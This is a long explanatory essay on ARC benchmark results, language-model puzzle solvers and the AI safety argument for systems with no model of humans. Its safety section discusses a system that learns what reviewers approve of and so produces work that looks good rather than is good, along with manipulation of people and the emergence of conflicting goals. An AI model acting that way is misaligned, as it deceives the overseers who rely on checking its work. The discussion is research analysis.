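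The model used advice so well partly because its rule language already included objects, collisions and ways to win. It had more trouble with remarks such as "orange is like terminator", which rely on knowledge that human writers and readers share. As in LARC, language helped most when the reader already had the relevant concepts.

Designers who leave language out of a system therefore lose a source of human assumptions as well as a means of giving instructions. Hand-written commands and puzzles made by people also contain such assumptions. People don't seem to need language to hold these assumptions. Capone cites an experiment by Kean and colleagues in which two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, worked out hidden rules as well as healthy participants did and passed the rules on by gesture or drawing.

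ARC's tasks exclude language by design, but this does not keep out language priors if the solver has already learned from text. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a solver pretrained on large amounts of Python code lets these priors in "through the back door". To exclude them, designers would also have to keep text out of the training data.

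## Large language models that now solve most of the puzzles

Large language models, networks trained on vast amounts of human writing and program code to predict text, now achieve most of the highest ARC scores. They start from random weights, and nobody has to give them a list of core knowledge. But their training text contains more about objects, numbers, shapes and goals than any person could read, and some models have also trained on ARC's own puzzles.

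### Scores since 2024

For years, language models were among the weakest ARC solvers. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing power. o3 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of steps before it answers and can try an idea and drop it. It had also seen puzzles in this format before. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) cite reports that o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and they think other leading models probably had too.

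Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was slower. A year after o3, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% and the best system that made a model refine its own answers scored 54%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one such system, built by the company Poetiq, that has a language model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, fixes the errors and combines several independent runs. Johan Land then reached 72.9%, at about $39 per puzzle, by having models work on each puzzle separately as text, as an image and as code.

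The last ARC-AGI-2 competition ended in December 2026. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won it with 91.25% on the private set, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. People averaged 66% on ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | o3 | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computing |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Best commercial model | 37.6% |
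| By June 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Land's solver | 72.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Chen's system | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%; 99.9% with its provider's memory features |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%; 100% with its provider's memory features |
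| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March and July figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the December figures come from Faisal.

Astra also learned the games from less experience than people needed. ARC Prize found that, with the memory features, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

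The two scores for each version of Astra come from different set-ups. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with these features and 35.2% without them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100% by building a larger system around it.

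In these cases the weights did not change, so whatever the models had learned about objects or goals was there all along. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 was therefore poor evidence that a model lacked core knowledge.

### How coding agents solve a puzzle

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading competition systems, which uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source language model with 176 billion weights. To run the model on four small graphics processors, the developers removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight. The system runs without internet access and has twelve hours for the whole test, or a few minutes per puzzle.

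For an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, it goes through these steps:

1. Several agents, each with its own workspace, start on the puzzle independently. An agent here is a session in which the model can write files and run code.
2. Each agent writes a program that is meant to turn the input grids into the output grids, and tests it.
3. A further session, the refiner, inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate answers.

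In ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tests its ideas about the rules with short bursts of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The model's weights don't change during a game, so everything it learns goes into these files and its running text. The best submissions on the public leaderboards scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard uses the semi-private set, while prizes depend on scores on the private set.

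This method still generates programs and checks them, but the generator is a language model. Wind's program generated its chains of operations in much the same way for every puzzle, whereas a language model reads the demonstrations first and gives most of its probability to programs that seem to fit them.

In *From Reasoning to Generalization* (2025), Lei, Lipovetzky and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write a plan in words and then a Python program, and try again up to 12 times until a program fitted the demonstrations. It solved 30.75% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. Wind's program solved 30.8% of the same puzzles, but computed millions of grids for each one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the puzzles had been online since 2019 and o3-mini may have seen them. Even so, a language model evidently has some sense of which concepts to combine, which the hand-written solvers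 had seemed to lack.

Python is a risky language for this purpose, though, because a program can treat each demonstration as a special case. Such a contrived rule is hard to write in a domain-specific language for grids. Lei and colleagues also had the models write code without a plan, and the results for the two stronger models suggest that their programs often treated demonstrations as special cases.

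| Model and method | Programs that fitted every demonstration | Of these, right on the test |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, code only | 210 | 127 |
| o3-mini, plan first | 142 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, code only | 158 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, plan first | 86 | 66 |

Without a plan, Gemini found a program that fitted the examples for 158 of the 400 puzzles, but 101 of those programs were wrong. When it first wrote a plan in words, the number of wrong programs fell to 20. Planning didn't raise o3-mini's total score, which was 32.5% without a plan, and the two weaker models rarely produced a program that fitted by accident, with or without a plan. But when the two stronger models first put a rule into English, it was more likely to be the one the puzzle's author meant. The rules people can easily put into words seem to overlap with the rules they put into puzzles, as one would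 expect if both reflect the same assumptions.

Jeremy Berman, who held the record on ARC more than once, eventually stopped using programs. His later system evolves instructions in English instead, and *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists it at 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. An English instruction can include the phrase "the odd one out" without defining it, so the model that carries out the instruction has to supply the meaning.

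Land's solver deals with wrong rules at a later stage, when a model acting as judge reads the reasoning behind all the candidate answers together and picks the most convincing. The judge's standard for what is convincing is also a prior. Land reports that the judge often recovers a correct answer that only a minority of attempts had reached.

### Core knowledge added in stages

If language models were short of core knowledge, giving them some should raise their scores. Lei and colleagues tested this with a system called KAAR, which adds Chollet's priors to the model's instructions in three stages:

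- Objects. An image-processing program divides each grid into components, by contact and colour or by other schemes such as cutting the grid in half, and lists their coordinates.
- Geometry, topology and number. The program adds each component's size, shape, symmetry and number of holes. It also says which components touch or contain one another, and which are the largest or the most common.
- Goals. The model picks the most relevant of ten kinds of action, such as recolouring, moving or extending something. It then has to say which components the action applies to and under what conditions.

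After each stage, the model tries to write a program. If the program reproduces every demonstration, KAAR runs it on the test input. Otherwise, KAAR moves to the next stage. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the largest black area blue and the smallest orange. The first stage can list the black areas, the second can identify the largest and smallest, and the third can suggest recolouring them.

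| Model | Without added knowledge | With added knowledge | Extra puzzles solved, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 30.75% | 35.00% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 16.75% | 21.75% | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 14.25% | 21.00% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 7.75% | 12.75% | 20 |

All four models improved. The strongest, o3-mini, improved least, possibly because it already had more of the knowledge, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

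Besides concepts, KAAR gives the model a ready-made list of the objects in each grid, with coordinates. A model that reads a grid as rows of digits may have the concept of an object and still fail to identify which digits belong to one. The gains could therefore come from better perception rather than from supplying a missing concept. The third stage has little to do with goals in the psychologists' sense, since "recolour the largest area" doesn't describe an agent trying to achieve anything. The stage is closer to a short list of commands from a domain-specific language.

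The same remedy has helped with ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a system that turns the raw grids into objects and relations for an open-weight model. Early attempts with open-weight models had scored at most 0.27% in the official competition, often restarting the game repeatedly without finding a goal. The finished system scored 16.53%, and the paper attributes the earlier failures to perception, not planning. A few weeks later, Frieder's system scored 75.56% in the same competition, and Frieder's summary of its components mentions no core-knowledge module. Supplying objects and relations seems to help most when a model can't yet find the objects on its own.

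### Do right answers come from the intended rule?

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute used ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles each built around one idea, to test whether models' right answers rest on the intended rule. Beger and colleagues report that models sometimes reached the right answer through an unintended shortcut, and sometimes found a plausible rule but failed to carry it out. Judging a model by accuracy alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate its grasp of the intended concepts.

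PotARCin, the group's 2026 test, asks for more than the output grid. For each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, a model sees the usual demonstrations and has to do five things, each in a fresh session:

- write a program that carries out the rule on new grids;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
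- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

Beger and colleagues tested five models from earlier in 2026. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84% to 89% of the ordinary answers right, but the five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 drew the correct output but failed every other test. The models also ranked differently on the two measures, with Kimi K2.5 getting the lowest ordinary score but passing all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

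Some of this drop is expected because a model has to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models' self-contradictions are better evidence of a problem. Beger and colleagues looked at cases where a model had written a correct program in one session and then got another test wrong in a different session. The program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time, so in most cases the model had given an answer that its own rule excluded.

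The group also wrote 50 new puzzles, which no model could have seen. On these, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. Scores may have fallen partly because the new puzzles are harder, since the designers place them between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. Familiarity with the old puzzles may also have raised the earlier scores.

These results don't show that people understand the rules better than the models do, because nobody has given people the five tests. People get about 60% of the ordinary answers on these puzzles right with one attempt, so many would probably fail at least one of the five tests too. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger models have appeared since. The results are good evidence that a correct grid doesn't reliably indicate a firm grasp of the rule, but much weaker evidence about how models compare with people.

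The kinds of errors the models accepted bear more directly on human priors. The wrong pairs in the second test came from several sources, including mistakes people had made on the same puzzles and the outputs of deliberately damaged programs. All five models accepted the human mistakes more often than the program outputs. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 21% of the human mistakes and 11% of the program outputs, while GPT-5.4 accepted 8% and 2%. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of the human mistakes.

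Beger and colleagues suggest that a person's mistake often follows from a related but wrong reading of the rule, or contains a slip that is hard to spot. If the first explanation is the main one, the models are misled by the same wrong rules as people, which we would expect if they shared people's assumptions. We would have no particular reason to expect it if the models relied on shortcuts entirely unlike human reasoning. But the designers of the new puzzles made some of the errors themselves and presumably wanted them to be convincing, so the very high rates on those puzzles are weaker evidence of shared assumptions.

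The study also gives an example of two programmers differing on how far a puzzle's rule extends. The grids are 3 by 3, each row contains one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Hodel's code for producing new examples extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Another programmer's code keeps to 3 by 3 grids, and both versions fit the demonstrations. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on Hodel's broader versions of the puzzles, the programs were right only about 3% of the time. The researchers don't count this against the models, because a solver had little reason to expect the broader rule.

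### The notes Astra wrote while playing

In the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a model can retain information only by writing it in its notes, so the notes show how it divides up a game. ARC Prize examined Astra's notes and found that it had invented a shorthand. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms and the other numbers are lengths. In another, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

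When Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with maze_solver.py and added combat_solver.py and patrol_solver.py as the game became more complicated. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

These notes contain most of the priors on Chollet's list: objects that keep their identity from turn to turn, exact numbers, positions and rotations, and figures that patrol. "Patrol" and "combat" are also words from human games and stories, and nothing in a grid of coloured cells is labelled with them. Astra seems to have recognised something familiar, much as one human player took an object for a teleport pipe.

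The notes might have looked similar without any human priors. Programmers wrote the games with objects and rules in mind, so describing a frame in those terms takes less space than listing its 4,096 cells. A learner that only searched for short descriptions could therefore also arrive at objects, as CompressARC did when it began to mark the centres of squares. But Astra usually needed fewer actions than people, which left little time to discover objects from scratch, so it probably had a prior for them from the start.

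Other systems include this expectation in the model's instructions. Zeng and colleagues have the model first decide which parts of the screen are objects and which properties matter. The model then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen, and uses it to plan its moves. The system scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models. That figure is somewhat generous because the researchers used a stronger model to replay the games that went badly and kept the better result.

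### Innate knowledge and knowledge learned from people

These results refute one version of the necessity claim, that only a solver with innate core knowledge can do ARC. Language models start with random weights and now do better than the average person on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet himself had given up the idea that someone has to hard-code core knowledge, and it would be hard to defend after 2026.

Large language models learn from human text and code, much of which describes objects, quantities, places and purposes, so their success doesn't show whether a solver could manage without assumptions that come from people. Many have also trained on ARC puzzles, and their developers choose what else they train on. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues warned of "knowledge-dependent overfitting", in which a model does well because its training covered the kind of task on the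 test.

By a rough estimate, these models bring far more information to a puzzle than its demonstrations contain. The demonstrations of a typical puzzle, three pairs of 90-cell grids, contain about 1,800 bits if we store every cell separately. At three bits each, the 176 billion weights in Frieder's system contain about half a trillion bits, though most of that has nothing to do with coloured grids. The efficiency claim says that a learner needs human priors to learn from so few examples. A solver that uses half a trillion bits to learn a rule from 1,800 is the kind the claim would lead us to expect, so it is not a counterexample.

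A much smaller system poses a better challenge. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The best of the small networks trained only on ARC had reached 11.1% there, so their difficulty in combining rules was not a fixed limit. If the new network also learned only from puzzles, a solver can do about a third of ARC-AGI-2 without training on text, although people would still have designed the puzzles it learned from.

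It is also possible that human text taught the models something more general than core knowledge, such as how to form a guess, test it and drop it if it fails. The timing supports this, because the models that Chollet credited with core knowledge in 2024 were failing at ARC, and later improvements came largely with longer reasoning, programs that the models can run and correct, and better memory.

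Puzzles with scrambled cells, which would probably defeat most people, could help show whether a model relies on assumptions about space and objects like our own. If its score fell as far as a person's, its success on the ordinary puzzles must depend heavily on such assumptions.

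## Giving tasks by example to a system with no model of humans

Language models that learn about objects and numbers from human text also learn a lot about people, including what they want and what persuades them. Some AI safety researchers think a very capable system would be safer if it knew nothing about people. Its users would still have to tell it what to do, and worked examples like ARC's seem to let them do so without words.

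### Why leave people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the case for systems with no model of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean a model of people's values learned from what people say, do or approve of, or a model that imitates some other part of human thinking.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that work that looks good is better evidence of quality when the system that produced it has no model of people. Suppose an advanced system designs a transit network, and its designs for made-up test cities look sensible and come with good arguments. A system with no model of people cannot have aimed at looking good to them, so the design probably is good. But if the system has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers better than the passengers. They compare such a system to a student who studies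 past exam papers instead of the subject.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and the reviewers pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes then has a 50% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of the reviewers raises the pass rate for bad designs to 60%, that chance falls to 14%.

Leaving out models of humans doesn't remove the problem completely, because engineers who reject every design with a visible fault and then adjust the system will gradually select for faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection to be weaker, because it acts only when the engineers revise the system rather than throughout the system's own search.

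Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A sign error in an objective about solving puzzles will make the system bad at puzzles, but the same error in an objective about human welfare could make it work against human welfare. A system that predicts people accurately also needs little more to manipulate them. Two further arguments are more speculative. A detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict goal-seeking people might develop goal-seeking parts. They think modeling people increases the second risk only slightly.

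Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a more concrete version in 2020 under the name STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it considered nothing else. Hubinger thought that solving technical problems such as protein folding might be valuable enough to justify a system limited to them. But he pointed out that a strong enough problem solver might still acquire goals that conflict with people's, or build a second model that did consider the outside world. STEM AI also couldn't help researchers align other AI systems, since its safety would depend on not thinking about people, so it might speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the means to control it.

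Rohin Shah of DeepMind raised other objections in a conversation with Garrabrant published in 2021. Shah agreed that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, but thought the amount of modelling depends mainly on the task, with physics needing little and marketing a lot. He also doubted that developers could train a system to reason well about science in general without letting it learn from people, because it would then need a process like evolution to discover how to reason. He accepted that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows this is possible for particular problems. Garrabrant, who was less optimistic than Shah about oversight, thought researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but had little hope that they could tell honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking.

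The two agreed that people reveal more about themselves when they give feedback on a system's reasoning than when they judge only its results. They didn't discuss ARC, but this seems to count in favour of its format, because a demonstration gives the correct result without the reasoning behind it.

More recent research makes it easier to imagine a model that lacks knowledge of one subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed words and parts of words about an unwanted subject from training text. In models with 1.8 billion weights, this made training on that subject about 7,000 times less efficient. Knowledge of humans would be much harder to filter out, because people wrote nearly all the text, usually for other people. A filter that deleted every mention of psychology would still leave the writers' assumptions in the text.

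Other researchers would keep human text but change what a system does with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls narrower AI an obvious way to reduce the risks, but proposes a general system, Scientist AI, that would distinguish whether a statement is true from whether someone said it. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the system's predictor could consider people's claims and goals without accepting the claims or adopting the goals. Its training would not reward it for the effects of its predictions, which should remove the incentive to manipulate anyone. The system would still know a lot about its reviewers, so its safety would depend on that training working.

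### Three kinds of assumption

Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that a system without human models is hard to use. Someone has to turn a vague wish into an exact task, and written specifications usually leave out something people care about. Examples avoid the need for language, but a solver given just a few will find the intended rule only if its prior roughly matches the person's. The designers may therefore have to restore some of the information about humans that they left out.

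Whether this defeats the purpose depends on which assumptions they put back. Some assumptions are about the world, some are about agents and their goals, and some are about the person who chose the examples. Neither Kumar and Garrabrant nor Hubinger makes this division, which is an inference from their arguments and the ARC results. A human model here means any part of a system that represents or predicts people's beliefs, wishes or behaviour.

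By that definition, assumptions about objects, number and space are not a model of humans. For example, the assumption that touching cells tend to move together can help predict what happens in a grid, but not what a person will do.

The assumption that some things act efficiently to reach goals is harder to classify, because it isn't specifically about people but is the main thing one needs to predict a person. A system that has it and is later given data about people could apply it to them with little further learning. It therefore seems best to treat it as part of a human model and leave it out where possible. Leaving it out may do little harm on ARC's grid puzzles, since Chollet thought a solver might manage without it.

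Assumptions about the person who chose the examples clearly are a human model. People who teach by example usually try to be helpful, and a learner can exploit this by asking why the teacher chose these examples over others. The formula for learning from demonstrations then becomes

$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{rule}) \times P(\text{a person would choose these examples} \mid \text{rule}).$$

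The demonstrations can now change the ranking even among rules that fit them all. In the invented puzzle, the answer was either the colour with the most objects or the colour with the fewest cells, and a solver with an object command favoured "most objects" by 16 to 1. Suppose the solver also predicts that a person who meant "most objects" would show such an ambiguous grid one time in ten, and a person who meant "fewest cells" one time in two. With the same grids, this prediction about human behaviour alone lowers the odds to 3.2 to 1.

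A solver doesn't need this kind of reasoning. The hand-written solvers and CompressARC treat demonstrations as plain data, without modeling why people chose them. This loses some information, so people may have to provide more examples.

### Does an idea of natural objects already describe people?

One can object that assumptions about the world depend more on people than this division suggests. In the puzzle from Li and colleagues where red cells that touch only at their corners form one shape, the file doesn't specify that corners count as contact. A programmer who writes an object command has to decide whether they do, and that choice reflects something about human vision. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly say that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers. Shah thought a system would always need some information about human preferences to do anything people like.

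A researcher known as davidad has proposed a strict test for training data: it should be just as likely in a world with different physics where octopus-like minds had built the AI. One can ask a similar question about each assumption. The expectation that hidden objects continue to exist probably passes the octopus part of the test, since newly hatched chicks have it too. The rule about corners might not. CompressARC's assumption that answers contain no new colours surely fails, because it reflects a habit of ARC's puzzle writers.

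As the objection says, a preference for natural objects carries information about people, but what a system could do with that information matters more than how much of it there is. A system trying to deceive a reviewer would benefit from knowing which arguments reviewers find convincing, but hardly from knowing that shapes that meet at a corner count as touching.

Shared perception has one drawback for safety, even if the system has no model of its reviewers. The more closely a system's assumptions match ours, the less independent our checks on it become, because a reviewer with the same idea of a natural rule as the system will tend to overlook the same mistakes. Beger and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in language models, which accepted people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles more often than the outputs of damaged programs. Those models had learned from human text, so the finding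 doesn't show that an object command alone would have this effect.

### How FlashFill ranks its guesses

Millions of people have used a system that learns tasks from examples. FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, infers text edits. A user with a column of names types the result they want for the first name, and FlashFill fills in the rest.

In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) describe a user who wanted to put "Mr." in front of each name and typed "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". FlashFill's programs build the output from fixed text and pieces copied from the input. The "M" has to be fixed text, because "Roger" has no "m". But the "r" could be fixed text or could come from either end of "Roger", and FlashFill's language has over a thousand ways to extract it. There are also more than 10,000 ways to copy "Roger", so over ten million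 programs fit this one example. One takes the first letter of the name in lower case, which would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon".

Single letters can't always be treated as fixed text. Another user wanted "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser", where the "M" has to come from the name. A third wanted the city from "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". "The third word made of letters" and "the text between the first two commas" both give "Cambridge", but for an address in Los Angeles the first rule gives only "Los".

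FlashFill originally preferred the smallest and simplest program. It favoured programs that joined fewer pieces together, for instance, and simple categories of character over complicated ones. Rishabh Singh and Sumit Gulwani replaced this with a ranking learned from data. Each part of a program gets a score

$$f = w_0 + w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_m g_m,$$

where each *g* is a feature, such as how long a copied piece is compared with the whole output, whether the text on either side of it is fixed, or how often people's tasks use a given pattern. There are 33 features in all, spread over three levels: the positions where a copied piece starts and ends, the pieces, and the way they fit together. Training sets the weights *w* to reduce

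$$\sum_{\text{examples}} \operatorname{sign}\Big(\max_{\text{wrong programs}} f \; - \max_{\text{right programs}} f\Big).$$

This adds 1 whenever a wrong program ranks first and subtracts 1 whenever a right one does. A program counts as right if it fits all the examples for a task, and wrong if it fits the example in question but fails on another. Singh and Gulwani used a smooth approximation of this so that they could adjust the weights by gradient descent.

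The 175 tasks came from Excel's product team and help forums, and each had five examples. The ranking was trained on some of the tasks and tested on the rest. The table shows how many examples FlashFill needed on 123 test tasks.

| Examples needed | Simplest program first | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 tasks | 91 tasks |
| One or two | 18 tasks | 110 tasks |
| All five | 72 tasks | 4 tasks |

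The average number of examples per task fell from 4.17 to 1.48. The older figure is probably too low, because most tasks reached the maximum of five. When Singh and Gulwani trained the ranking on only a fifth of the tasks, about 35, the average rose only to 1.52. The ranking added only about 20 milliseconds to each task.

This is cleaner evidence for the value of priors than most of the ARC comparisons, because the programming language and the examples stayed the same and only the ranking changed. It also counts against a general preference for simplicity, at least in the hand-written form that FlashFill used. But the priors that helped were about capital letters, commas and initials, which are not core knowledge because no infant knows about them. These priors helped because they suited the people who set the tasks.

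Singh and Gulwani's ranking predicts which program a user wants, and they fitted it to what earlier users had wanted. By the definition above, that makes it a model of people's wishes, though this is an inference, since they do not discuss human models. The model is also harmless, because its 33 weights hold about a thousand bits, at 32 bits each, and nothing in them could help FlashFill flatter or mislead anyone. Asking only whether a system contains a human model is therefore too crude. Shah suggested a scale from 0 to 10, and FlashFill would be very near the bottom.

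### What a designer could do about the two-rule puzzle

A designer who wants a system to choose "most objects" over "fewest cells" has several options. The comparison below is based on reasoning from the puzzle's arithmetic and other solvers' results, not on an experiment.

| Choice | Effect on the two rules | Cost | Human information it lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an object command by hand | Favours "most objects" by 16 to 1 | A programmer must foresee the concepts, and each one enlarges the search | The programmer's idea of an object |
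| Build in symmetries | None | The system does badly on tasks that break them | Very little, apart from the convention that colours are arbitrary labels |
| Train on human-made tasks | Favours whichever type of rule people use more | Hundreds of tasks, and a prior that is hard to inspect | A large sample of what people find worth asking |
| Add a separating example | Eliminates "fewest cells" | The user must foresee the confusion, for every new task | The answer, and the user's choice of example |
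| Let the system ask | Eliminates one of the two | The user's time, and computing to find a good question | The answers |

Symmetries don't help choose between these two rules because both already respect them. If someone turns the grid or swaps red and blue, "most objects" and "fewest cells" each still give the matching answer. Symmetries do help against other rules, such as "red if the grid has more than six coloured cells, otherwise blue". That rule treats the two colours differently, so a system that treats colours as interchangeable would assign it a much lower probability.

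Training on human-made tasks is the option closest to FlashFill's ranking. It saves users the most effort but also gives the system the most information about people. The tasks need not mention people, and a small network trained only on ARC puzzles is very unlikely to learn to persuade anyone. The danger would grow with the range of tasks, since a collection that included scheduling meetings or writing advertisements would teach the system about its users directly.

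A separating example, a demonstration that fits only one of the two rules, works whatever the system's prior is, but the user has to think of it. Someone who sees objects may never think of "fewest cells" as a possible reading, so they won't know to exclude it.

A system that asks questions avoids this difficulty. It looks for a grid on which the rules that still fit the examples give different outputs, and asks the user for the right one. In the two-rule puzzle, it could show the test grid, and the user would say "red". Gulwani and Jain (2019) also treat interaction with the user as part of programming by example, along with search and ranking. Most users could answer some of these questions at a glance. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018), for instance, describes two programs that fit the same example but turn "Yoshua Bengio" into "Y Bengio"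 and "s Bengio".

The number of questions depends on the prior. If each answer eliminated half the remaining programs, narrowing FlashFill's ten million candidates for "Mr. Roger" to one would take 24 questions. The system could stop much sooner, because its candidates only need to give the same outputs for the names in the user's column. But it can't wait until every possible rule gives the same outputs, since some contrived rule always gives a different one. It has to ignore rules below some probability, which again requires a prior. The user has to supply, for each new task, whatever information needed to pick out a rule isn't already in the prior.

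How the system chooses its questions also matters for safety. A fixed procedure, such as always asking about the grid that divides the remaining rules most evenly, needs no model of the user. If developers instead trained the system to ask questions that users liked or found easy, it would begin to learn about users.

For a system meant to have no model of humans, the best combination is probably symmetries, a small set of object commands, and questions about whatever those leave unclear, though it would be tedious to use. FlashFill's users want to save a few minutes, so Microsoft had good reason to prefer a ranking that usually needs one example. But someone who wants a new protein from a very powerful system could spend the time to answer a hundred questions. Chollet hoped that a machine that solved ARC would readily understand human demonstrations because it shared our priors, but a system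 that asks questions could work with fewer shared priors.

### Molecules and other technical problems

Core knowledge is the wrong prior for many of the scientific problems STEM AI would work on. Infants expect objects to affect each other only by touching, but charged atoms attract and repel each other across empty space. Most ARC solvers assume that a puzzle's mirror image follows essentially the same rule, but two drug molecules that are mirror images of each other can act very differently in the body.

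Developers can train large models on scientific data instead of text. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025) describes two such models, Walrus and AION-1, which learn physical processes shared by several fields. Shirley Ho, the project's leader, argues in the foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) that this knowledge transfers between sciences, much as a person who speaks seven languages easily picks up an eighth.

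There is also evidence that a model of this kind can learn a rule from examples. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA. They encoded eight-bit strings as DNA letters, showed the model pairs of strings that followed one of 100 hidden rules, and asked it to apply the rule to a new string. They gave the same problems, written in digits, to the language model Qwen3.

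With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo2 got over 40% right, and the largest Qwen3 got nearly 35%. Evo2 therefore learned to follow examples without any human text, which suggests that this ability doesn't depend on language. But it needed far more than three examples. With one example, it did much worse than guessing the most common output, and even the largest version didn't clearly beat that guess until it had 16. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so 128 examples cover half of the possible cases.

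The two models also did well on different rules. Evo2 flipped every bit correctly in 62.5% of trials, while Qwen3 never did. On one rule that shifted the string by one place, Qwen3 was always right and Evo2 was right half the time. Breslow and colleagues suggest that this is because such shifts are very rare in DNA, where moving the sequence by a single letter can ruin a whole protein. These figures are rough, since each rule had only eight trials, and Qwen3 did far better when the strings contained the familiar digits 0 and 1. The explanation is still plausible, and if it is right, Evo2's prior came from biology. Such a prior could be very useful for designing genes, but a person who gave Evo2 three examples of a shift could not expect it to infer the rule.

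Critics of davidad's test doubt that much useful engineering could pass it. To design a faster processor, a system has to know how present-day factories work, which tools are available, and what would count as a working chip, which people normally explain in words. Only a few narrow parts of the problem would be the same in a world without humans. The objection is strong for large projects but much weaker for a question such as which of a thousand molecules will bind to a given protein.

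For questions like whether a molecule binds to a protein, the rule to be learned doesn't depend on what anyone had in mind, as it does in ARC. People still have to choose the protein and decide which side effects they would accept, and those choices are no easier to specify. But when two rules that fit the examples disagree about a molecule, the system can request a laboratory measurement instead of asking a person, and the result contains no information about what anyone wanted.
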